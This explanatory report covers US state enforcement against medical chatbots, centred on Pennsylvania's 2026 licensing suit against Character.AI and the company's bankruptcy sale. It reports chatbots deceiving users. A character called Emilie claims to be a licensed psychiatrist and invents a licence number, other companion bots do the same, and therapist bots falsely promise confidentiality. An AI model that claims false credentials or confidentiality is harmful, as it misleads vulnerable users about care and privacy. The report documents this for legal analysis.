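# State Licensing Enforcement and FDA Inaction on Medical Chatbots After Pennsylvania's Character.AI Lawsuit

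## Who regulates medical advice and medical software in the United States

On 1 May 2026 the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine, which licenses the state's doctors, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI. One of the platform's chatbots had presented itself to a state investigator as a licensed psychiatrist. The board relied on a licensing statute decades older than the technology. Lawyers have since interpreted the suit as a sign that states will police health chatbots with existing laws, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that reviews medical products, largely stays out. Evaluating that interpretation requires some knowledge of state licensing law, state consumer-protection law and federal medical device law.

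In the United States, roughly speaking, states decide who may practise medicine, and the FDA decides which drugs and devices companies may sell. In its handbook *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) traces the states' authority to the Tenth Amendment, under which they may legislate for the health and safety of their citizens. Every state has used that power to pass a medical practice act, which defines medicine, forbids practising it without a licence, and sets up a board to enforce the ban.

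Congress acknowledged the division in 1997, in a section headed *Practice of medicine* in the United States Code (2024). Under that section, federal device law does not limit a health care practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* describes the section as Congress's recognition of the constitutional limits on federal power over medicine. Its wording is fairly narrow, however. The FDA can still regulate how companies sell and label devices, and the section offers no obvious protection to a company that provides software directly to the public without a practitioner.

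The division is much harder to apply to a product that asks about symptoms and recommends a treatment, as a doctor would, than to a surgeon and a scalpel. Utah, for instance, lets a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions by AI, and both the state and the company regard this as the practice of medicine and therefore as something for the state to regulate. An article from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the same service meets the FDA's definition of a device. Both could be correct, since neither definition excludes what the other covers.

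### What a practice act forbids

Practice acts differ from state to state, but FSMB's *Guidelines for the Structure and Function*, a 2021 model text that legislatures may adapt, shows how they generally work. Under its definition, anyone who advertises, or represents "in any manner", that they have authority to practise medicine is practising it by making that claim. Anyone who offers or undertakes to prescribe a drug for another person, or to diagnose or treat a disease by any means or device, is also practising medicine. The definition also covers using the title "Doctor" or "Physician" in an occupation concerned with treating disease, except by licensed members of other healing professions who make their field clear.

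The model prohibits anyone without a licence from doing anything that falls under this broad definition of practice. It exempts medical students in training, people who help in an emergency without charge, those who give a household remedy to a relative, and religious healers, among others, but it has no exemption for software. Practice takes place where the patient is, so a company in California can break Pennsylvania's law through a conversation with somebody in Pittsburgh.

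There are two ways to break such a law. Unlicensed practice means doing, or offering to do, what the act reserves to licence holders. Holding out means presenting oneself as a licensed professional, whether or not any treatment follows. The law firm Cooley, writing about the Pennsylvania case in 2026, notes that a platform "need not deliver clinical care in the traditional sense" to violate that state's statute. The distinction matters for chatbots because a transcript in which one claims a medical licence is simple evidence of holding out, while it is hard to decide when a sympathetic conversation about low mood becomes psychiatry.

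State medical boards handle enforcement. Most are made up of volunteer physicians and some members of the public, usually appointed by the governor, and are funded by licence fees. Some share investigators and lawyers with other state agencies. A board's most familiar sanction is suspending or revoking a doctor's licence, which has no effect on a company that never had one. Under the FSMB's model, a board can also investigate unlicensed practice, issue subpoenas, seek civil penalties, ask a court for an injunction to stop it, and pass evidence to prosecutors. The model would make unlicensed practice a felony for both individuals and corporations, and would extend the offence to anyone who causes or assists it.

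Ryan Wesley Brown of the law firm Duane Morris is fairly confident that these powers apply to software. Brown writes in *No AI Law, No Problem* that practice acts are usually technology-neutral, and that a tool can trigger them if it offers diagnostic impressions, recommends treatment or suggests that it holds a licence. Sherman (2026), an FSMB lawyer, is more guarded in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. Sherman told a conference of regulators, in a personal capacity, that when a tool acts inside a professional's practice, their authority covers the professional, but whether it also covers the tool is "a statutory question".

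The FSMB itself seems to have doubted that every medical practice act plainly covers machines. In 2024, according to a summary on JD Supra, it advised boards to review their definitions of practice to ensure oversight of those who provide care, "human or otherwise". The disagreement may matter less than it first appears, because a state can sue the company instead of the software, and the company is a legal person that can obey an injunction. Whether the chatbot's words count as the company's own conduct is a harder question.

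### Consumer-protection law and its different test

The second set of state laws applies to businesses in general, not just to medicine. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, according to a casebook on H2O, a platform for open legal textbooks. *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* reports that most of these statutes follow either the Federal Trade Commission Act or a uniform act on deceptive trade practices, and that many have broad wording that courts interpret liberally.

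The usual test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. According to ABA's *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, the FTC looks for a misrepresentation, omission or other practice that misleads a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. An attorney general who follows this approach has to show that the public was likely to be misled about something that mattered, whereas a medical board has to show that someone without a licence did an act reserved for licence holders or claimed to hold a licence.

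Either offence can occur without the other. A healer who tells every client that she has no licence, then diagnoses them and prescribes drugs, breaks the practice act without deceiving anyone. A properly licensed doctor who sells a worthless cure with false advertising misleads his customers, even though he may lawfully practise medicine. For a chatbot company, the difference most clearly affects the value of a disclaimer. A prominent notice that a character is fictional bears directly on whether the chatbot would mislead a reasonable user. It is a much weaker defence to a charge of diagnosing someone without a licence, and lawyers can argue either way about its effect on a charge of holding out.

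Attorneys general also have tools better suited to dealing with large companies than a licensing board's. According to *Consumer Protection* (Stempson, 2018), a chapter in the handbook of the National Association of Attorneys General, most can demand documents and sworn answers before filing a lawsuit. They can also settle without suing through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company promises to change its conduct. Breaking that promise is typically evidence of a violation. Court cases can end in injunctions, refunds to consumers and payments to the state. Attorneys general often pool their staff in multistate investigations.

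In practice, they may use both kinds of law at once. On 9 December 2025 a group of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about harmful chatbot conversations. The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The attorneys general wrote mostly about flattering or false outputs and the safety of children, and warned that these problems may breach laws on deceptive practices. They also stated separately that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license", citing licensing statutes from several states. That claim goes well beyond holding out, because it treats the advice itself as the offence, even if the chatbot never claims any credentials.

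### When software is a medical device

Under federal law, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. According to FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of the agency's online guide for software makers, "intended use" refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from what they say about the product, how they designed it, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a company cannot settle the question just by saying its product is not medical. There are exemptions, notably for low-risk wellness products and some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA can also choose not to enforce rules that do apply.

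ChatGPT Health shows how much room for argument this leaves. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records that they upload. The company stated that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reject that wording as a defence in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). They argue that users will predictably ask the service what is wrong with them, and that if OpenAI has not built in restrictions to prevent this, the omission is part of the design and therefore evidence of intent. Applied strictly, this reasoning would make almost any unrestricted chatbot a device. It is more persuasive for a product that is marketed under the name "Health" and stores users' medical records than for a general assistant that occasionally receives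 medical questions.

### One dose, three bodies of law

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes types his blood sugar readings into a chatbot and asks how much insulin to take tonight. The chatbot replies with a number of units.

The FDA has already treated software with a very similar function as a device. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, a prescription-only app that talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and gives them insulin instructions. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) classifies the app as a drug dose calculator. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose, and the app bases its instructions on those settings. The law firm newsletter Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a fixed algorithm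 calculates the doses and the language model only handles the conversation. UpDoc therefore leaves the medical judgment with a licensed person.

The man's chatbot has neither safeguard, and all three bodies of law could apply to it. Recommending an insulin dose to a particular patient looks like undertaking to treat a disease, which a practice act reserves for licence holders. An attorney general could allege deception if the company advertised the chatbot as being as reliable as a doctor, or if the chatbot claimed to be one. Software that calculates insulin doses for diabetics also has, on its face, a medical purpose.

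Yet the same reply could also fall outside all three. The company can say it supplied general information, as a textbook does, and that neither it nor its software practised medicine. If the chatbot truthfully described itself as an AI that makes mistakes, it may not have misled anyone, even if the dose was dangerous. The company can also say it built a general tool with no medical purpose, and the FDA may decide not to test that claim.

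### Three kinds of chatbot

The strength of these arguments depends largely on what sort of chatbot the man was using. Companies build or market dedicated health chatbots, such as ChatGPT Health or UpDoc, for medical questions. These companies will find it hardest to deny a medical purpose, so device law is the natural place to start. Some of these products also have ties to a hospital, insurer or clinic, which puts a regulated organisation and licensed professionals within a state's reach. Martin and Peile give Amazon's Health AI as an example and contrast it with ChatGPT Health, a standalone product.

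General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on any subject. Their intended use is much more contestable, although people use them heavily for medical and psychological questions. Steptoe notes OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. If an assistant calls itself an AI and claims no credentials, a state has little basis for a holding-out case and is left with the harder argument that the advice itself was unlicensed practice.

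Role-play chatbots speak as characters. Character.AI, the best-known role-play platform, has more than 20 million monthly users, who can design and share characters. Its operator markets it as entertainment, so a medical purpose is harder to establish than it is for a health app. But a character whose profile describes it as a doctor will tend to stay in character when a user asks about its qualifications, and may name a medical school and give a license number. Role-play platforms are therefore the most exposed to a charge of holding out as a licensed professional.

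## Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI, from investigation to bankruptcy

Pennsylvania's case is based on one role-play character that claimed to have a medical licence. The case came out of a wider search for chatbots that pose as professionals, which the state began about three months before it sued.

### The task force and the character called Emilie

In February 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro announced an AI task force in the Pennsylvania Department of State, which houses the state's professional licensing boards. According to the Shapiro Administration's announcement of the lawsuit, the task force's 12 members examine whether AI companion products are engaging in unlicensed practice and whether licence holders are using such products improperly. The department also opened a form, a hotline and an email address for residents to report chatbots. After the suit, officials indicated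 that more could follow, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026).

Meanwhile, the governor's budget proposal called on legislators to pass new laws requiring age checks and parental consent for companion bots, action when a child mentions self-harm or violence, and periodic reminders that the user is not talking to a human. It also called for a ban on sexual or violent content featuring children. None of these measures would forbid a chatbot from claiming to have a medical licence, presumably because the administration thought existing law already did.

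The evidence comes from one state employee's session on Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the case, describes how a professional conduct investigator created a free account using his government email address. He was in Harrisburg, the state capital, which put the conversation within the board's jurisdiction. He created his own character to speak through, then searched the site for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. He chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

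The investigator told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years, and was fully registered as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not a valid number for practising medicine in the state.

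As the state's lawyers explain in the petition, a language model predicts which words are likely to follow the words it already has. Here those words included a profile describing a psychiatrist, and a patient's question about the psychiatrist's licence. In most stories that begin this way, the psychiatrist has a licence, so the model can write a plausible licence number without looking anything up and without anyone at the company having typed it.

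The investigator's account is strong evidence of what the software wrote. He verified the facts subject to criminal penalties for false statements, and the board knows which licences it has issued. The account is much weaker evidence of harm or scale. Emilie had had about 45,500 interactions with users by 17 April 2026, but that figure does not show how many people were involved, how many asked about its credentials, or how many believed the answers. Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania licence only in reply to a direct question. The governor's announcement refers to several characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, but the petition gives details of only one, and users have created more than 18 million characters on the platform.

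### What the Medical Practice Act forbids

These gaps may not matter much to the board's case, because the statute requires very little proof of consequences. The board sued under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act of 1985 and relies mainly on two sections. The first, 63 P.S. 422.10, lists four kinds of conduct reserved for medical doctors unless the act provides otherwise. The table pairs each kind with the facts in the petition that seem relevant to it.

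| Conduct reserved to medical doctors | Facts that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Practising medicine and surgery | Emilie responded to the investigator's symptoms by raising depression and offering an assessment |
| Purporting to practise medicine and surgery | It claimed seven years of practice and said it could do the assessment as a doctor |
| Holding forth as authorised to practise through the use of a title | Its profile read "Doctor of psychiatry" |
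| Otherwise holding forth as authorised to practise | It claimed a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false number |

The act uses "holding forth" to mean holding out. The titles it lists include "medical doctor", "physician" and "doctor of a designated disease", and their abbreviations. It does not list "psychiatrist", but the list is expressly open-ended, and its last item would also cover a claim to be licensed that used no title.

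The board concentrates on two forms of holding out, arguing that using the title of psychiatrist and giving a false licence number are both unauthorised practice. It does not allege that Emilie diagnosed the investigator or prescribed anything, so this is mainly a holding-out case, even though the petition describes the offence throughout as the unlawful practice of medicine. Focusing on holding out was probably prudent, since a transcript proves it far more easily than it proves treatment.

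The second section, 63 P.S. 422.38, makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a current licence, and allows the board to ask a court for an injunction. The board does not have to show that the conduct injured any individual. If the court finds unlawful practice, it "shall enjoin" the offender until the offender obtains a licence. That wording appears to leave a judge less discretion than usual, although the section also adopts the procedure of an ordinary injunction suit. Because Character Technologies will not qualify for a medical licence, the injunction would in effect be permanent. It would not rule out other civil or criminal proceedings over the same conduct.

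The section on injunctions covers practising medicine and offering to practise it, but the ban on holding forth appears in the other section. The board connects the two by treating all four kinds of conduct as the act's definition of unauthorised practice, a reading the company could contest.

Character Technologies could also contest whether Emilie's words were the company's conduct. In one paragraph, the board says the company breaks the law "by allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor while talking to the public. In another, it says the company itself engages in unauthorised practice through the use of its AI system. The first description resembles a charge of failing to supervise, while the second treats the software as the company's instrument.

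The petition asks only for an order that the company cease and desist from the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery. The board does not ask for a fine or specify what the company would have to change. Character Technologies might try to comply by deleting every character described as a doctor, or by keeping those characters and preventing them from claiming real credentials. The act's ban on titles points towards deletion, at least for users in Pennsylvania.

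The Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would bind the company while the case continued. The law firm Dechert also describes the suit as seeking one. The petition contains no such request, so the state would have had to make it separately.

### One count, from the medical board

The plaintiff is the State Board of Medicine, acting through the Department of State, whose own lawyers signed the petition. The board and the department are both part of the governor's administration. Attorney General Dave Sunday, who is elected separately, is not a party to the case, though the governor's office says it works closely with his office.

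The choice of plaintiff shaped the claim. The petition has one count, for violating the Medical Practice Act, and none under consumer-protection law. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the state accused the company's chatbots of deceiving users into thinking they were getting advice from a licensed professional. Some users may well have been deceived, but the board has not pleaded deception as a legal claim and does not have to prove it. In return, it gives up the refunds and penalties an attorney general could have sought.

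The board filed the case on 1 May 2026 in the Commonwealth Court, a statewide court that hears suits brought by the state government. The governor announced it on 5 May as the first enforcement action of its kind "announced by a Governor". The claim needs that qualification because Kentucky's attorney general had sued the same company in January under consumer-protection law.

### The company's answer

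Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* quotes a Character.AI spokesperson, who declined to discuss the litigation but called the site's user-created characters "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The spokesperson added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers saying that the character is not a real person and that users should not rely on it for professional advice.

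The state's lawyers do not mention these disclaimers in the petition, either to deny that the investigator saw them or to explain why they should not count. The omission is understandable in a case about what the chatbot claimed, but a court would almost certainly want to know what else was on the screen.

On the facts alleged, the character contradicted the disclaimers. A user who asks a fictional psychiatrist whether she holds a licence in his state may be playing along, or he may be trying to find out whether the fiction has ended. In the second case, he has to weigh a general notice at the edge of the chat against a specific reply that names a city and a licence number. The company's position would be stronger if its software had dropped the role at that point and told the investigator that Emilie was not a doctor.

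The other half of the reply concerns who created the character. Dechert, like the company, treats Emilie as a user's creation. If so, a member of the public wrote the profile, and the company's model generated the claim to a Pennsylvania licence. Who supplied which content affects the company's legal defences, including Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others.

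The petition came with the standard notice giving a defendant 30 days from service to respond. The state sent the papers by certified mail and arranged personal service on 1 May, so a response would ordinarily have been due around the beginning of June. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the company has responded or that the court has held a hearing or made a ruling. The board's theory therefore appears untested in court, and the claims about Emilie remain unproven.

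### The same behaviour on other sites

Character.AI was not unusual. In June 2026 Spotlight PA (2026), a newsroom that covers Pennsylvania's government, published the results of an experiment modelled on the state's investigation. A reporter used online articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter selected a ready-made character or, where necessary, entered a description to generate a doctor, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis (White, 2026).

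Characters on five of the sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number when the reporter asked for one.

Ten chatbots are a small sample, and a few conversations cannot establish how often a product behaves this way, since the same model may answer differently the next time. The procedure also mixed ready-made doctors such as Emilie, which a site offers to anyone who searches for them, with doctors that the reporter had just created by describing them. The second kind is closer to a private game, and it is harder to identify anyone it would mislead, although the software made up the licence number in both cases.

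About a month after Pennsylvania's well-publicised lawsuit, half of the chatbots in the test were doing what the state had sued over. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI chatbots impersonate physicians in Pennsylvania despite tightening regulations* describes the behaviour as widespread and largely continuing unimpeded. That seems fair for role-play and companion sites. The reporter tried only those, so the experiment provides no evidence about general-purpose assistants or dedicated health chatbots.

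It also gives some idea of the task force's workload. An investigator can collect the evidence for a holding-out case in a single session, but each lawsuit binds only the company it names. Unless other companies change their products for fear of being sued, the state has to pursue each site separately.

### Bankruptcy and the exception for state enforcement

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, in case 26-11603 (BLS). Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its debts and, in many cases, the sale of its assets. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), a blog post based on the court papers.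 CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* highlights lawsuits by families who say their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Pennsylvania's suit probably added little to the company's financial problems, because it asks for no money.

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay under section 362 of the federal Bankruptcy Code. The stay halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and private plaintiffs such as these families generally have to file claims in the bankruptcy case instead. The code exempts government bodies enforcing their police or regulatory power, which includes enforcing laws that protect public health and safety. They can start or continue a case, obtain an injunction, and ask a court to set the amount of a penalty, but they cannot collect the money outside the bankruptcy.

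The medical board's petition appears to fit the exception comfortably, since it enforces a licensing law and seeks only an order to stop. In *Penn Terra* (1984), a close precedent, Pennsylvania's environmental agency had asked the Commonwealth Court to order a bankrupt coal company to repair its mining sites. The federal appeals court that covers both Pennsylvania and Delaware held that the automatic stay did not block the agency, even though compliance would cost the company money. An order to stop a chatbot from claiming a medical licence should be easier to defend, because obeying it would cost far less than restoring a mine.

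Bankruptcy therefore did not automatically stop Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character Technologies. It did change what the state could gain by continuing, because the company was now trying to sell the product in dispute.

### The attorneys general's notice of 14 October

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia submitted a 28-page notice to the judge, Brendan Shannon. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade news site PPC Land, describes the notice in detail. The attorneys general warned the company and any buyer about regulatory problems they would have to deal with, but did not sue or object to a sale. Sunday joined on behalf of Pennsylvania, according to the list of signatories in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer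 Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Both of Pennsylvania's enforcement offices were by then involved with the company, under different bodies of law.

Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a family brought a wrongful-death suit in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the possible violations they found included chatbots posing as licensed professionals, children's exposure to sexual content and self-harm, weak age checks and misleading safety claims. The states had tried to negotiate terms with the company on these issues but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. They attached the medical board's petition, Kentucky's complaint and a private lawsuit from Texas to the notice as exhibits.

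The attorneys general set out nine conditions that a buyer would have to meet, including removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. This goes well beyond the medical board's case. The board's authority covers medicine in one state, so it could not have asked for the removal of a fake lawyer or a fake therapist who never claimed to be a physician. Other conditions would require age checks that do not rely on self-declared birthdates, safeguards for users in crisis, limits on training models with chat content, and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

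The concerns about false credentials and data are connected because people are likely to tell a supposed psychiatrist things they would not tell a cartoon character, and Character.AI keeps a record of both conversations. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company collected private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles through its characters, some of which could present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

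None of the nine conditions was binding. The states could enforce their existing laws against a buyer, but the conditions themselves would become binding only if the buyer agreed to them or the judge ordered it to comply.

### The dispute over selling users' chats

The states made little progress at first. At a hearing on 30 October the judge indicated that he would overrule their objections to the bidding rules, and he issued the order setting those rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed a model contract for prospective buyers of the app. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the contract included none of the nine conditions. The contract also excluded investigations by attorneys general from the events that would count as a serious deterioration in what the company was selling, so the company was asking buyers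 to accept the regulatory trouble as part of the purchase.

Meanwhile, the Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge about conversations with chatbots posing as therapists. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letter, which enclosed a January 2026 report on Character.AI's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. A researcher had tested five of them, and all five claimed that the conversation was confidential. In the federation's own testing, one chatbot replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

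This evidence supports the holding-out charge more strongly than Emilie's licence number does. Confidentiality is one of the main protections a real licence brings, because a psychiatrist has a legal duty to keep a patient's secrets and can lose the licence for breaking it. The chatbots promised confidentiality without any such duty, and ten months after the report the company was preparing to transfer the chats to a buyer.

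On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million, as lead bidder for the app, its AI models and its user data. Ten days later 42 attorneys general publicly opposed the sale. It involved more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The states argued that the buyer would not be obliged to honour users' requests to delete their data, Giella reports in Newsweek's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

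Part of the disagreement is about what the company had promised. According to a lawyer interviewed by Giella, the attorneys general say the sale conflicts with the company's statements that it would not sell users' personal information. Bot Mutiny, however, interprets the privacy policy as allowing a transfer. This matters legally because the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data mainly where a company had told its customers that it would not hand the data over.

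The states won one safeguard when the court, at their urging, ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog at first objected to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. They withdrew their objections after the bidder disclosed that its financial backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

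Smirks and Pangs won the platform at the 1 December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the Character.AI team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney will separately pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds.

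Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the new owner will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. This is a concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. The attorneys general argued in October that, because of inadequate age checks, the company had probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data. The exclusion also does not protect adults who confided in characters like Emilie.

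The sale still needs the judge's approval. He has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.

### Whether the buyer takes on Pennsylvania's case

Buyers in bankruptcy usually acquire the seller's assets without its past liabilities. Character Technologies is asking to sell "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in the Character.AI team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The appeals court that decided *Penn Terra* has interpreted the power to sell on such terms broadly. In 2003 it allowed American Airlines to acquire the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA free of employees' discrimination claims, even though those claims had nothing to do with mortgages or liens.

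The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, before the auction raised the price, also called for a court order finding the buyer not liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closes. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that the order must not impose obligations the buyer has not agreed to. The contract itself did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after closing.

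If the judge approves a sale on similar terms, the new owner will probably not be held responsible for Emilie's conversation with the investigator. Character Technologies would remain the defendant in the Commonwealth Court but would no longer operate the platform, so an order to stop practising medicine would have little effect. The court might then dismiss the case as moot, or the board might withdraw it. Either way, the suit that lawyers treat as a model for state enforcement would end without a decision on whether its approach works.

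A sale order can protect a buyer from old claims, but it does not exempt the buyer from a state's licensing law once it runs the business. Smirks and Pangs has said that it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but its public commitment does not mention characters that pose as doctors. If one of them claims a Pennsylvania licence in January 2027, an investigator can ask the same questions and the board can file a new petition against the new owner based on that conversation alone, as with the first petition.

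## How lawyers read the lawsuit

By the end of June 2026 at least nine American law firms had published commentaries on Pennsylvania's suit. Most treated it as part of a larger change in how governments deal with health chatbots. Their interpretation combines four claims, which later events can test separately:

- States are leading the enforcement of the law against health chatbots.
- Existing laws are enough for this, without new ones written for AI.
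- The FDA has authority over these products and is not using it.
- The result is an uncertain patchwork of rules.

No firm argues for all four, and the sharpest disagreement is over whether existing laws are enough.

### Akin's version

*States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (Becker, 2026), a short article from the law firm Akin dated 20 May, comes closest to this report's full interpretation. Becker writes that other medical boards could bring cases like Pennsylvania's, and that some states might also use their restrictions on corporations practising medicine. Several states have passed laws aimed at health chatbots, which ban AI systems from using professional titles, limit mental health chatbots or require disclosures. Utah's prescribing programme is the permissive exception, although the state's medical licensing board reportedly wants it suspended. By contrast,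 Becker writes that the FDA "appears to be on the sidelines", as it had taken no enforcement action against medical chatbots and had issued no specific guidance on them.

Becker also argues that a chatbot practising medicine under state law is potentially a medical device that needs FDA clearance or approval, because diagnosing and treating disease are central to both definitions. Federal law excludes some clinical decision support software, but only when health professionals use it, so a chatbot for patients cannot rely on that exemption. A state that won an unlicensed-practice case could therefore also help to show that the company was selling an unapproved device.

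This argument fits the Pennsylvania case less well than it may seem. The board's case is mainly about holding out, which has no equivalent in device law. The board could therefore win its injunction over Emilie's licence number without showing that anyone intended the software to diagnose or treat disease. Even a finding that a chatbot had diagnosed a patient would only be evidence of its maker's intent, which the FDA would still have to prove. Becker's wording allows for this, since the article describes chatbots "actually practicing medicine" as only "potentially" devices.

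### How much of a trend one lawsuit shows

MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026) placed the suit in a "growing trend" a week after the board filed it, but a single untested petition is weak evidence of a trend. The firm's main other examples were a Federal Trade Commission action against a "robot lawyer" and a New York bill on chatbots that imitate licensed professionals. Both show that officials were worried about AI posing as professionals, but neither is an example of a state enforcing an existing law against a health chatbot. The FTC action was a federal case about a different profession, and the New York bill was not yet law.

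Other firms give better examples. McDermott's *Character flaw* (2026), published on 18 June, cites the Florida attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI over how it promoted ChatGPT, and a Texas investigation of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that began in August 2025. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, notes that Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) cites a January 2025 advisory from California's attorney general, which states that only humans can hold a medical licence there.

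These examples are reasonable evidence that states were active, but Pennsylvania did not start the activity, because three of the four came before its lawsuit. All four came from attorneys general. There was almost no record of action by medical boards, even though campaigners had been asking for licensing enforcement for most of a year. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America had sent a complaint about therapy chatbots to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states. The federation's response to the Pennsylvania suit, *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* (2026), called it an "innovative approach" and expressed hope that it would be "the first in a long line of actions", which suggests that no such series of actions existed yet.

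The more careful lawyers made conditional predictions. Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) argues that any state with a broadly worded ban on unlicensed practice could copy Pennsylvania's approach, but that whether others do will probably depend on its success. Jordan Cohen of the law firm Akerman made a similar prediction in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*. Cooley considers it "too early to say" whether the case will lead to many others like it, although the firm thinks licensing boards now have a roadmap. If the sale of Character.AI ends the case before it is decided, other states won't have the result that Troutman and Cohen expected them to wait for.

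Law firms also sell compliance advice, and clients are more likely to buy it if they believe 50 states are about to enforce old statutes against them. McDermott ends its note by inviting readers to contact its lawyers, Alston & Bird promotes its tracker of state health laws, and Cooley's note includes a warning that it may count as attorney advertising. This doesn't make their legal analysis wrong, and most of them hedge their predictions. But firms have little to gain from telling hospitals and software companies that a suit against a role-play site may not have much to do with them.

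### Whether existing laws are enough

Brown, writing for Duane Morris, makes the strongest claim for existing law, that the Pennsylvania case "already shows" that the lack of an AI statute leaves no regulatory gap. McDermott similarly argues that regulators need not wait for new legislation. Both have a point that existing law lets regulators act sooner, since the Medical Practice Act was already in force when Emilie gave out a licence number. But Brown also notes that no court has ruled on the allegations. Until one does, the suit shows only that Pennsylvania's officials believe there is no gap.

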